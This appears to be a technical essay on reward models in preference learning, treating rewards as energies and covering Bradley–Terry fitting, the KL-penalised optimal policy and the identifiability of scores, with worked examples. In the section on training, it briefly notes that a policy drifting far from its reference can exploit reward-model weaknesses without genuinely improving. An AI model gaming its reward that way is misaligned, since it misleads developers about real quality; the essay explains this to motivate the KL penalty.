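# Reward Models as Energy Functions: Ranking and Calibrated Likelihood in Preference Learning

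## Reward models, pairwise preferences and energies

A reward model is a function that gives each language model response a single number, with higher numbers for responses that people are more likely to prefer. Developers use this number to pick the best of several responses and to train language models to produce better ones. To build a reward model, developers usually ask people to choose between two responses to the same prompt, then fit the scores to many thousands of these choices.

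Machine learning also has an older kind of score, the energy, which takes its name from statistical physics. Better answers have lower energy, so negating a reward turns it into an energy. This loses no information and lets us apply existing theory on how to use scores that are not probabilities.

### How developers build a reward model

Here x is a prompt, y is one complete response and r(x, y) is the reward. The language model is a probability distribution π over responses, called a policy in reinforcement learning. It handles text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in y gives π(y|x), the probability of the whole response.

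Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard way to turn a raw language model into an assistant. Developers first fine-tune the model on example responses written by people. They then collect comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher rewards. They use comparisons because demonstrations are expensive and because qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct answer. Choosing the better of two drafts is much easier than writing a demonstration. One pair in PRISM, a dataset of human feedback, concerns the name of the South African president. The language model Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. A standard training record contains the prompt, the two responses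 and the choice, but not how much better the preferred response was.

The reward model is a language model with a different last layer. Ordinarily, the last layer converts an internal summary of the text, which is a long list of numbers, into one score per token in the vocabulary. Developers replace this layer with a "head" that has a single output. If φ(x, y) is the internal summary of prompt x and response y, the reward is the weighted sum η·φ(x, y), where η is a list of weights of the same length as the summary (4,096 numbers for the LLaMA 7B model and 8,192 for LLaMA 70B). Training adjusts η and the rest of the model together.

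The summary φ matters because each response is compared so few times. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a response typically appears in only one comparison. They contrast this with a public arena that ranks chatbots, where 130 language models were compared more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. An arena can estimate each chatbot's strength from its own results, but a reward model has to predict a response's score from its features, and most of the responses it will score have never been compared with anything.

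Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave an early large demonstration in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They released 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained reward models to predict which summary a person would choose. A 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with such a reward model wrote summaries that people preferred to the human-written reference 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only from example summaries.

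*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models and extended the method from summaries to general instructions. Labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine responses give 36. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. The team fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

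The recipe has since changed more in its data than in its form. *IdeaReward* (2026) trains language models of 8 billion parameters to score research ideas, using the same kind of loss on 19,670 pairs, but an automatic procedure builds the pairs from peer reviews, citation data and the judgments of other language models. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) distinguishes pointwise reward models, which score one candidate in isolation, from two alternatives. Pairwise models need a second candidate for comparison, and generative models write their verdicts in words, so they tend to produce yes-or-no judgments or coarse ratings. Interpreting rewards as energies requires a number for every response, which only a pointwise model supplies.

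### The Bradley–Terry formula and its loss

The link between choices and scores is a formula from 1952 that statisticians first applied to contests such as sports. Each competitor has a positive strength, and the chance that one beats another is its share of their combined strength. If the strength of a response is the exponential of its reward, the formula becomes

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

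where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Only the gap between the two rewards enters. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, a gap of 2 means 88% and a gap of 3 means 95%. Put another way, the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds.

Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions that leads to this formula. Every response has a fixed true utility. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each of the two utilities and picks the larger total, and the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution across annotators. Replacing the logistic distribution with a Gaussian gives another classical model, Thurstone's. Both models rank the responses in the same order, but the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities differ. If one pair splits 88 to 12 and another splits 99 to 1, the gap in the second pair is 2.3 times the gap in the first under Bradley–Terry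 and about 2.0 times under Thurstone's model. The relative sizes of reward gaps therefore depend partly on which distribution is assumed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, recommends treating Bradley–Terry as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process, useful mainly because it gives a simple loss.

For a pair in which the annotator chose y_w (the winner) over y_l (the loser), that loss is

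loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

The loss is 0.13 if the winner leads by 2, 0.69 at a tie, and 2.13 if the winner trails by 2. Training fits a logistic regression on score differences, adjusting the scores to reduce the average loss. For each pair, the gradient with respect to the gap has size 1 − σ(gap), so it is small when the model already orders the pair confidently (0.12 at a lead of 2) and large when the pair is badly misordered (0.88 when the winner trails by 2).

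On a pair where all annotators agreed, a wider reward gap would always lower the loss. Disagreement keeps the gap finite. The InstructGPT labelers agreed 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally contested, that rate would imply a split of about 84 to 16, and the loss would be lowest at a gap between 1.6 and 1.7. Real pairs surely vary, with some obvious and others almost evenly split, and a good reward model would give them different gaps.

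The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the loss, and developers set the zero point by convention. For example, Stiennon and colleagues shifted their rewards so that the reference summaries averaged zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the Bradley–Terry approach as dominant in current practice and warns that the absolute value of a reward has no intrinsic probabilistic meaning.

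### What developers do with the score

Selection is the simpler use. In best-of-n, a developer samples several responses to one prompt, scores each and returns the one with the highest reward. This assumes only that, for a given prompt, the raters who supplied the training data are more likely to prefer a response with a higher score. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) interprets rewards this way.

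Training a policy asks for more. The usual objective is to find the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) over responses y drawn from π − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ is the reference policy, typically the language model after fine-tuning on demonstrations, and λ > 0 sets the weight of the penalty. The KL divergence KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over responses drawn from π, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as π shifts probability toward responses that π₀ rarely produces.

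According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps its outputs close to those on which the reward model was trained. The second effect matters because, as Liu and colleagues note, a policy that drifts far enough can exploit the reward model's weaknesses without genuinely improving.

This training no longer relies only on reward models. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces how recipes grew from InstructGPT's three steps to many rounds, with a large role for rewards based on checks that a program can run, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. The recipe for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 adds preference-based reward models to these verifiable rewards in the last stage, to refine the model's general behavior. When no program can check the answer, training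 still needs a learned score in place of human judgment.

### Energies and the partition function

An energy-based model attaches a number E(y) to every possible configuration y, low for plausible or desirable configurations and high for the rest. To turn energies into probabilities, take the exponential of the negative energy and divide by the total:

p(y) = exp(−E(y)) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(−E(y′)) over all configurations y′.

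The sum Z is the partition function. With a prompt x, both the energy and the partition function depend on it, and a temperature λ sets how sharply the probabilities respond to the energies:

p(y|x) = exp(−E(x, y)/λ) / Z(x).

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with rewards 2, 1 and −1 and therefore energies −2, −1 and 1. At temperature λ = 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, Z is 10.48, and the probabilities are 71%, 26% and 4% after rounding. At λ = 0.5, the probabilities are 88%, 12% and 0.2%. The order is the same at every temperature, but the probabilities depend on λ and the gaps between rewards.

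With three responses, Z is a short sum, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different responses of exactly 100 tokens, and no computer can score them all. LeCun, Chopra and colleagues (2006) described the difficulty in the slides for their tutorial on the subject: "There are too many bad answers!" Language models avoid this sum by normalising one token at a time. At each position the probabilities of the 50,000 options sum to one, so the probabilities of whole responses do as well. Ou (2022), in *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing*, calls such models self-normalised, in contrast to energy-based ones. A standard reward model scores only finished responses, so it can't be normalised this way.

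Comparing two responses to the same prompt avoids the sum altogether. Dividing one probability by the other cancels Z(x):

p(y₁|x) / p(y₂|x) = exp(−[E(x, y₁) − E(x, y₂)]/λ).

Dai and Du (2026) explain in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that the partition function Z(x) depends on the input x and not on the candidate output, so the most probable output is the one with the lowest energy. Choosing the lowest-energy output works even for energies whose exponentials have no finite sum, provided a lowest energy exists. Z(x) does not cancel when comparing outputs for different prompts, because it generally differs from one prompt to the next.

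The Bradley–Terry formula is an energy-based model with two possible answers. When E = −r, λ = 1 and only y₁ and y₂ are allowed, Z has two terms and p(y|x) becomes the Bradley–Terry probability. *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) also notes that, with two answers, the general likelihood loss for energies reduces to log(1 + exp(E(good) − E(bad))), which is the reward-model loss in energy notation. Preference training therefore normalises over the pair the annotator compares rather than all responses. An 88% from a reward model is the chance of winning one comparison, and it doesn't indicate how probable either response is among the 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses.

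### What a decision needs, and what a probability needs

The tutorial's lasting contribution to this subject is the view that energies can support a decision without being normalised. A robot that must steer left, right or straight ahead needs the correct action to have the lowest energy, and the other energies are "irrelevant, as long as they are larger". LeCun and colleagues then describe more demanding uses, starting with ranking, which requires the right order among all the answers. Detection, such as deciding whether part of an image shows a face, compares an energy with a threshold, so the energy's level matters. A full probability distribution becomes necessary when a person or another system will use the output as input, because energies come in arbitrary units and two separately trained models need not share a scale. Normalising the energies produces numbers between 0 and 1 that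 sum to 1, but whether these are good estimates depends on how training shaped the energies. Because computing Z takes a lot of computation, the tutorial advises against probabilistic modelling when the application doesn't need it.

Stated probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain, and her other percentages hold up equally well. A colleague who always halves her figures ranks the days in the same order but is not calibrated, because it rains on about 70% of the days to which he gives 35%. His forecasts are as useful as hers for choosing the best day for a picnic, but not for pricing insurance against rain. Calibration doesn't guarantee a useful ranking either, since a forecaster who quotes the long-run average every day is calibrated but gives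 every day the same chance of rain. Similarly, when a calibrated reward model gives one response a 70% chance of being preferred to another, that response should be preferred in about 70% of such pairs.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, since any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward identifies the same best response. This holds for selecting a response, but training with a KL penalty also depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged but doubles the reward a policy gains by moving away from π₀, while the KL penalty for that move stays the same. Which uses of a reward need only the order of the scores, and which need the gaps between them, their absolute level or a probability?

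## How a reward becomes an energy over responses

For any reward model, reference policy π₀ and temperature λ, the KL-penalised training objective has a unique, exact solution. The optimal policy is an energy-based model whose energy is the negative reward, and it depends on the sizes of the rewards as well as their order.

### Deriving the best policy

Fix a prompt x and let π be any probability distribution over responses. The KL divergence is an average over responses drawn from π, as is the expected reward, so both fit into one sum over y:

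J(π) = Σ π(y|x) · [r(x, y) − λ log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))].

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, find the maximum with a few lines of algebra. Taking −λ outside the sum gives

J(π) = −λ Σ π(y|x) · [log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) − r(x, y)/λ].

Because r/λ is the logarithm of exp(r/λ), the two terms in the bracket combine into one logarithm:

log(π(y|x) / [π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/λ)]).

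The sum now looks like a KL divergence, except that the weights π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) do not add up to one. Their total is the partition function

Z(x) = Σ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/λ),

and dividing the weights by it gives a proper distribution:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x).

Substituting Z(x) · π*(y|x) for the weights, and using the fact that the probabilities in π sum to one, leaves

J(π) = −λ · KL(π ‖ π*) + λ log Z(x).

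The term λ log Z(x) is the same for every policy. The other term is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique best policy, with score λ log Z(x), and any other policy scores lower by λ times its KL divergence from π*.

The argument requires that Z(x) be finite, which bounded rewards guarantee, and that the policy can be any distribution over responses. A neural network may not be able to represent π* exactly, and training may stop before it finds the closest policy the network can represent. The formula therefore describes the target of training, whatever the algorithm. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, stress that the formula follows from the objective alone.

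Dai and Du call a model of this form a residual energy-based model, which multiplies a base distribution by the exponential of a negative energy and then normalises the result. Here the base is π₀, so the reward only has to represent how the new policy should differ from it. We can fold the base into the energy by setting E(x, y) = −r(x, y) − λ log π₀(y|x), which gives the standard form exp(−E(x, y)/λ)/Z(x). A response can then have high energy because its reward is low or because π₀ rarely produces it.

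### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the worst response is the most likely. At λ = 1, the exponentials of the rewards are 1, 2.718 and 7.389. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities gives weights of 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478, which add up to Z = 2.793. Dividing each weight by Z gives probabilities of about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

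This compromise scores higher on the objective than either staying at π₀ or always answering C. Staying at π₀ gives an average reward of 0.70 with no penalty, for a score of 0.70. Always answering C gives a reward of 2, but its divergence from π₀ is log(1/0.2) = 1.61 nats, for a score of 0.39. The policy π* gives an average reward of 1.35 with a divergence of 0.32 nats, for a score of 1.03, which is log 2.793.

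At λ = 0.5, the penalty per nat of divergence is half as large. The exponentials become 1, 7.389 and 54.6, and the probabilities become about 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80. The average reward rises to 1.76 and the divergence to 0.92 nats. At λ = 3, the penalty dominates, and the probabilities are 0.38, 0.32 and 0.30, the reverse of the reward order. C has the highest reward whatever the value of λ, but under π* it is more likely than A only when λ is below 2/log 2.5, or about 2.2, where 2 is the reward gap between them.

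Adding 10 to every reward leaves the response probabilities unchanged. At λ = 1, it multiplies each weight and Z by e¹⁰, about 22,000, so their ratio stays the same. The added constant can differ between prompts. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any function of the prompt alone changes neither the preference probabilities nor the best policy. Doubling every reward at λ = 1, however, raises the probability of C from 53% to 80%. Halving λ has the same effect, because the formula depends only on r/λ.

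### Four distributions that are easy to confuse

Exponentials of rewards divided by their sum appear in several formulas, and the resulting percentages mean different things. For the three responses above, they are:

| Quantity | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Probability under π₀ | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Chance of beating A in a pair | – | 73% | 88% |
| Chance of being chosen as best of the three | 9% | 24% | 67% |
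| Probability under π* at λ = 1 | 18% | 29% | 53% |
| Probability under π* at λ = 0.5 | 4% | 16% | 80% |

The chance of winning a pair, which Bradley–Terry training fits, depends on neither π₀ nor λ, nor on any third response.

Calculating the chance that a response is ranked first among more than two responses requires a further assumption, usually the Plackett–Luce model, which Rafailov and colleagues use to extend Bradley–Terry to rankings. In this model, a rater picks the top response with probability proportional to exp(r), then picks the next from those that remain in the same way, and so on. A response's chance of being picked first therefore depends on which other responses are in the set. Adding a fourth response with reward 2 lowers C's chance from 67% to 40%, but C still beats A 88% of the time.

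Pairwise probabilities alone do not determine the chance that a response is ranked first. Suppose half of the raters rank the responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. The raters then split evenly on every pair, so Bradley–Terry gives all three responses the same reward, and Plackett–Luce gives each a one-third chance of coming first, even though no rater puts B first.

The policy's probability for a response is how often the language model writes it. This probability depends on the reward, π₀ and λ, so C's 53% isn't the share of raters who like C best or the chance that C is a good answer. If π₀ produces one response a thousand times less often than another, the rarer one needs an extra reward of λ log 1000, about 6.9λ, to become equally likely. A response with zero probability under π₀ keeps zero probability whatever its reward. The policy's probabilities match the Plackett–Luce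 first-choice probabilities if λ = 1 and π₀ gives every response the same probability, which no useful language model does.

These percentages assume the reward is known exactly. A distribution over possible rewards describes uncertainty about the reward, and each sample from it is a reward rather than a response. If the reward of C is equally likely to be 1 or 3, its mean is still 2, but the average chance that C beats A falls from 88% to 84%. A reward model with a single output doesn't give such a distribution, but an energy-based model can provide one by assigning an energy to each possible reward.

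### Bradley–Terry training as noise-contrastive estimation

Maximum likelihood is the direct way to fit an energy-based model. Each training step lowers the energy of observed data and raises the energy of samples from the model, but drawing those samples takes a lot of computation. Noise-contrastive estimation avoids this sampling by training the model to distinguish data from noise drawn from an easy-to-sample distribution.

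Dai and Du describe a ranking version of the method. It hides one data point among K noise samples, and the model has to find it. If p is the model's distribution and q is the noise distribution, Bayes' rule gives the probability that candidate i is the data point:

P(i) = [p(yᵢ|x)/q(yᵢ|x)] / Σₖ [p(yₖ|x)/q(yₖ|x)].

Every p contains the same factor 1/Z(x), which cancels. Now let the noise come from π₀ and let the model be π* at λ = 1. The ratio p/q is then exp(r(x, y))/Z(x). With one data point y_w and one noise sample y_l, the formula becomes

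P(y_w is the data point) = exp r(x, y_w) / [exp r(x, y_w) + exp r(x, y_l)] = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

This is the Bradley–Terry probability, and its negative logarithm is the reward-model loss. Dai and Du make the comparison for direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. The same algebra applies to an ordinary reward model.

The two methods use the same loss but produce their data differently. In noise-contrastive estimation, the data point comes from the distribution that the model is trained to match. In preference learning, both responses may come from π₀, and an annotator picks one. If we draw pairs from π₀ in the example and let annotators choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, about 35% of the winners are A, 34% are B and 30% are C. The policy π* would give 18%, 29% and 53%. The fitted rewards are still correct, because the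 loss uses only the probability of the choice given the pair. But a developer who fine-tuned a language model to imitate the winners would be training it toward the 35–34–30 split rather than toward π*.

The cancellation that reduces the compute needed for training also leaves Z(x) unknown. A binary version of noise-contrastive estimation classifies one sample at a time and learns log Z as an extra parameter, but it would need a separate constant for each prompt. After Bradley–Terry training, a developer who wants Z(x) has to estimate it, for instance by averaging exp(r/λ) over many responses sampled from π₀. Rafailov and colleagues note that this takes a lot of compute.

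The connection also suggests which comparisons to collect. A classifier learns little about the data from noise that is easy to recognise, so Dai and Du recommend noise that resembles the data. The counterpart in preference learning is a pair of responses close in quality, because training on pairs that the model already orders confidently barely changes the scores. More noise samples bring the method closer to maximum likelihood. The counterpart is to have annotators rank several responses and train with the Plackett–Luce loss.

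### How the energy reading developed

The idea reached language models from robotics and control. In *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) trained simulated swimming and walking robots with an entropy bonus, a reward for varying their actions. The best policy is again an energy-based model. In a task with many steps, the energy of an action has to reflect its consequences, so they defined it as the negative of a "soft Q-function", which adds expected future rewards and entropy bonuses to the immediate reward. The value of the current state is the temperature times the logarithm of the partition function. A language model answering a prompt is the one-step case, in which the whole response is a single action and the Q-function is the reward. The robots had no reference policy, so the base distribution was uniform. Haarnoja and colleagues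 credit the link between control and probabilistic inference to work from the late 2000s.

Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, applied the idea to sequences. They multiplied the probability from an ordinary sequence model by the exponential of a weighted sum of features, which gave each sequence an unnormalised probability. They then trained a second sequence model, the policy, to match the whole distribution that these values define. They noted that the unnormalised probability could also serve as a reward, but that maximising it would concentrate the policy on a few sequences.

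The test data were strings of 30 binary digits, all containing a fixed pattern. With 500 training strings, the final policy produced the pattern about 280 times as often as the original sequence model, averaged over several settings. With 20,000 strings, the two produced it nearly equally often. One feature recorded whether the pattern was present, so the energy provided information that the original model could learn only from more data.

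Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret π* as a Bayesian posterior in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference policy is the prior, and updating it on the evidence, exp(r/λ), gives π*. Their appendix treats exp(r) as the probability that a response meets the desired standard, which requires that rewards never be positive.

In the example, subtracting 2 from every reward meets this requirement. At λ = 1, the probabilities of meeting the standard are then 14% for A, 37% for B and 100% for C. If we draw responses from π₀ and keep each with its probability of meeting the standard, we keep 38% of the draws, and those we keep follow π* exactly. Subtracting 3 leaves π* unchanged but lowers the share we keep to 14%. We can't determine the right shift from comparisons, so the absolute chance of meeting the standard is not well defined, although the posterior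 π* is.

Pang, Xiong and Zhou (2024) later built on this interpretation in *ARM*, describing the target as a residual energy-based model and turning that description into a training method. They sampled several responses from the fine-tuned model, picked among them with probability proportional to exp(r/λ), and trained a new policy on pairs of the picked responses, using the reward model's preference probabilities as labels. On Reddit summaries, this policy had a win rate of 71.0%, compared with 63.5% for PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for this task. A policy trained to imitate samples from the same target reached 57.2%, so the learning method, rather than the choice of target, accounted for much of the gain.

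*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for the whole sequence of steps an AI agent takes, and notes that the proof is mathematically the same as the one behind variational inference, a standard method for approximating posteriors. The tutorial that Dai and Du published in December 2026 takes the energy interpretation furthest. They describe an energy-based model by its energy, its method of sampling or optimising, and its method of learning. In their account, KL-penalised training and sampling responses in proportion to π₀ exp(r/λ) target the same distribution, but the first does the extra computation during training and the second does it for each prompt. Best-of-n also fits the framework once the reward is suitably transformed.

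### What the reading explains and what it renames

The energy form explains why the KL penalty preserves variety. Korbak and colleagues note that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. In the example, it would always answer C. With the penalty, the target distribution includes some variety. They also note that Generative Distributional Control, which matches a target distribution directly and does not maximise an expected reward, performs about as well as KL-penalised training. They conclude that KL-penalised training works because it matches a distribution, and that calling it reinforcement learning is "just a redescription".

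Treating π* as a target also separates two kinds of failure. The reward may not reflect what people want, which makes the target wrong, or the trained policy may approximate the target poorly. At λ = 1, a policy that always answers C fails to match π* even if the rewards are perfect. The training method affects how a policy misses the target. Reinforcement learning minimises KL(π ‖ π*), so a policy that can't match π* tends to concentrate on some of the likely responses and drop others. Imitating samples from π* minimises KL(π* ‖ π), so the policy tends to cover all the likely responses but may include some bad ones.

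Calling −r an energy only changes the vocabulary and adds no information about the responses. The exponential comes from choosing the KL divergence as the penalty, not from human preferences. Dai and Du show in a closely related problem that other divergences replace the exponential with other functions, such as a power law. A developer can also define the target distribution without an exponential. For example, Korbak and colleagues suggest ruling out curse words by setting the probability of every response that contains one to zero and rescaling the rest.

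The formula also gives little help with practical choices such as the value of λ. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this, and say their account does not yet explain why the average reward during training grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that the Bayesian description becomes accurate only as training converges, and that in practice an explicit KL penalty often has much the same effect as stopping training once the policy reaches a chosen divergence. It reports that the penalty yields more of the learned reward at the same divergence but no more of the true reward.

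Tan and Hong use the energy form to prove a stronger result about a tuned model that repeatedly revises its own answers: the distribution of answers never moves further from a fixed distribution that favours better ones. They also need stronger assumptions, namely that the reward for a revision is the quality of the new answer minus the quality of the old one, and that the pretrained model moves between answers in a nearly reversible way. Neither assumption follows from fitting a reward model to comparisons.

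The energy form also doesn't show whether the fitted reward gaps between responses are the right size. If a reward model makes every gap twice as large as it should be, the formula still gives a valid distribution, but at half the intended temperature.

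## What pairwise comparisons reveal about the scores

Each comparison gives information only about the gap between two rewards. With enough comparisons and a correct model, we can recover the gaps between responses to the same prompt, but not the overall level of the scores. The unit of the scores depends on an assumption about the annotators. When comparisons are too sparse or preferences don't fit the model, even the order of the scores can be arbitrary.

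### A free constant for every prompt

The result of Rafailov and colleagues, that adding a constant for each prompt changes no preference probability, takes one line to prove. Let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), where c is any function of the prompt. Then

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + c(x) − r(x, y₂) − c(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂),

so no amount of same-prompt data can tell r and r′ apart.

Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a medical question at 3 and 1, and two poems at 0 and −2. A model that scores the medical answers at 0 and −2 and the poems at 3 and 1 fits the comparisons equally well, so the data don't support the claim that the weaker medical answer, at 1, is better than the stronger poem, at 0.

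A trained network still outputs some level for each prompt, but that level comes from its initial weights and from how it generalises. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning preference strength, gives the example of a dataset that compares poems only with poems and code only with code. Such data provide no basis for comparing the utility of a poem with that of a program.

The final layer of a reward model computes the reward as η·φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a summary of the prompt and response as features and η contains the features' weights. A pair therefore affects the loss only through the difference between its two summaries, φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂). A feature that records only the topic of the prompt has the same value in both summaries, so its contribution cancels. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which concerns fitting models to individual users, states that in general two sets of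 weights give the same choice probabilities exactly when their difference is orthogonal to every observed difference in features. The weights are unique if the observed differences span the whole feature space, which same-prompt pairs can't do when some features depend only on the prompt.

### The scale comes from the assumed noise

The logistic distribution has a scale s, which measures how inconsistent annotators are. With s included, the preference probability is σ([r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]/s). *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model from a more general one and lists s = 1 among the assumptions. Comparisons can't test this value, because doubling s and every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *The Missing Coefficients* instead removes the ambiguity by requiring the weights on several reward components to sum to one, then estimates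 s from the choices.

Setting s to 1 means that Bradley–Terry rewards are measured in units of annotator noise. For the same two responses, the fitted gap is 1 if hurried annotators prefer one of them 73% of the time, and 2 if careful annotators prefer it 88% of the time.

Noise can also differ between responses. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han et al., 2026) studies a model that gives each response a mean reward r and a standard deviation s. The preference probability is Φ((r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Bradley–Terry gives a gap near 0 both to two mediocre answers that nobody can tell apart and to two answers that divide opinion, whereas this model can distinguish the two cases. But multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number changes no probability, so Fang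 and colleagues conclude that comparisons alone can't determine the scale.

Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's model assume different noise shapes, so they also make different predictions for pairs that nobody has compared. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each 95% of the time, and nobody has compared A with C. Under Bradley–Terry, each score gap is 2.94, and the two gaps together imply that C beats A once in 362 comparisons. Under Thurstone's model, with Gaussian noise of unit standard deviation on the score difference, each gap is 1.64, and C beats A once in about 2,000. An experimenter could decide between the two shapes by comparing A with C many thousands of times, but preference datasets rarely repeat a pair even once.

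The gap between two responses' scores stays finite only if annotators disagree about which response is better. A pair with a single label has no disagreement, so if every response had its own free score, fitting a dataset with one label per pair would push every gap toward infinity.

*ResponseRank* attributes the finite score gaps seen in practice largely to the smoothness of neural networks. Suppose 100 pairs, each labelled once, are so similar that a smooth network must give them all roughly the same gap, and the more detailed answer wins 88 times. The loss is then lowest when the gap is log(88/12), or about 2. A network flexible enough to distinguish the pairs could memorise each outcome and keep widening the gaps, so their size would depend on when training stopped. On synthetic data with known utilities, the gaps learned by a Bradley–Terry model consistently correlated with the true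 ones. A method that also used annotators' response times as a signal of preference strength recovered the gaps better.

### When the best fit is not unique

Take four responses to one prompt, A, B, C and D. Annotators compare A with B 100 times, and A wins 73. They compare C with D 100 times, and C wins 73. Nobody compares a response from one pair with a response from the other. The likelihood is highest when A leads B by 1 and C leads D by 1, and each of these sets of rewards achieves it:

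| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First solution | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second solution | 1 | 0 | 11 | 10 |
| Third solution | 11 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

The solutions give different responses the highest score, so here the data don't even determine the order. If π₀ gives all four responses equal probability and λ = 1, the optimal policy produces A 37% of the time under the first solution and 0.003% of the time under the second.

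Comparing B with C would link the two groups. If each won half the time, the rewards would be 1, 0, 0 and −1, up to a constant. If C won every time, the best-fitting distance between the groups would be infinite. *ResponseRank* cites the classical condition for a unique fit, which is that the comparison graph must be strongly connected. This means that however we divide the responses into two groups, each group must contain a response that has beaten one from the other.

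No preference dataset meets this condition for all possible responses. In *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that one unsampled response is enough to make the solution non-unique, since its reward doesn't appear in the loss. They use this to argue for a different preference model, in which each response is compared with all others at once.

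Most responses in a preference dataset are not connected to each other through comparisons. When each response appears in only one comparison, as is typical, 40,000 comparisons form 40,000 separate pairs. Sun and colleagues cite a theoretical result that estimating N separate scores requires at least on the order of N log N random comparisons, which is about 900,000 for 80,000 responses, ignoring constants. Reward models work with far fewer because they predict scores from shared features.

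*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) extends connectivity to models with shared features. For any two candidate reward functions, the paper divides how much they disagree about the gaps in the compared pairs by how much they disagree across the test responses, ignoring any constant for each prompt. Connectivity is the lowest such ratio for any two candidates. If it is near zero, two reward functions can agree on nearly everything annotators compared and still differ on what the developer cares about. Connectivity is exactly zero in the four-response example.

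One experiment measured connectivity on real data by training a linear reward head on fixed embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. The test pairs came from one of these datasets, UltraFeedback, and a strong existing reward model labeled them.

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
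| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins (reward gaps), but it outperforms the two datasets with low connectivity, both of which focus on safety. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there are only four datasets, the best-performing dataset comes from the same source as the test, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperforms HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity.

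### When preferences do not fit the model

So far, we have assumed that the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the data incomplete. But the model requires reward gaps to add up, and real preferences may not satisfy this. Under the model, if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states the general test that scores can reproduce the preferences exactly only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. Passing this test doesn't show that the scores measure quality. Preferences also pass if annotators consistently favor concise answers or familiar formats, even if this leads them to pick the worse response.

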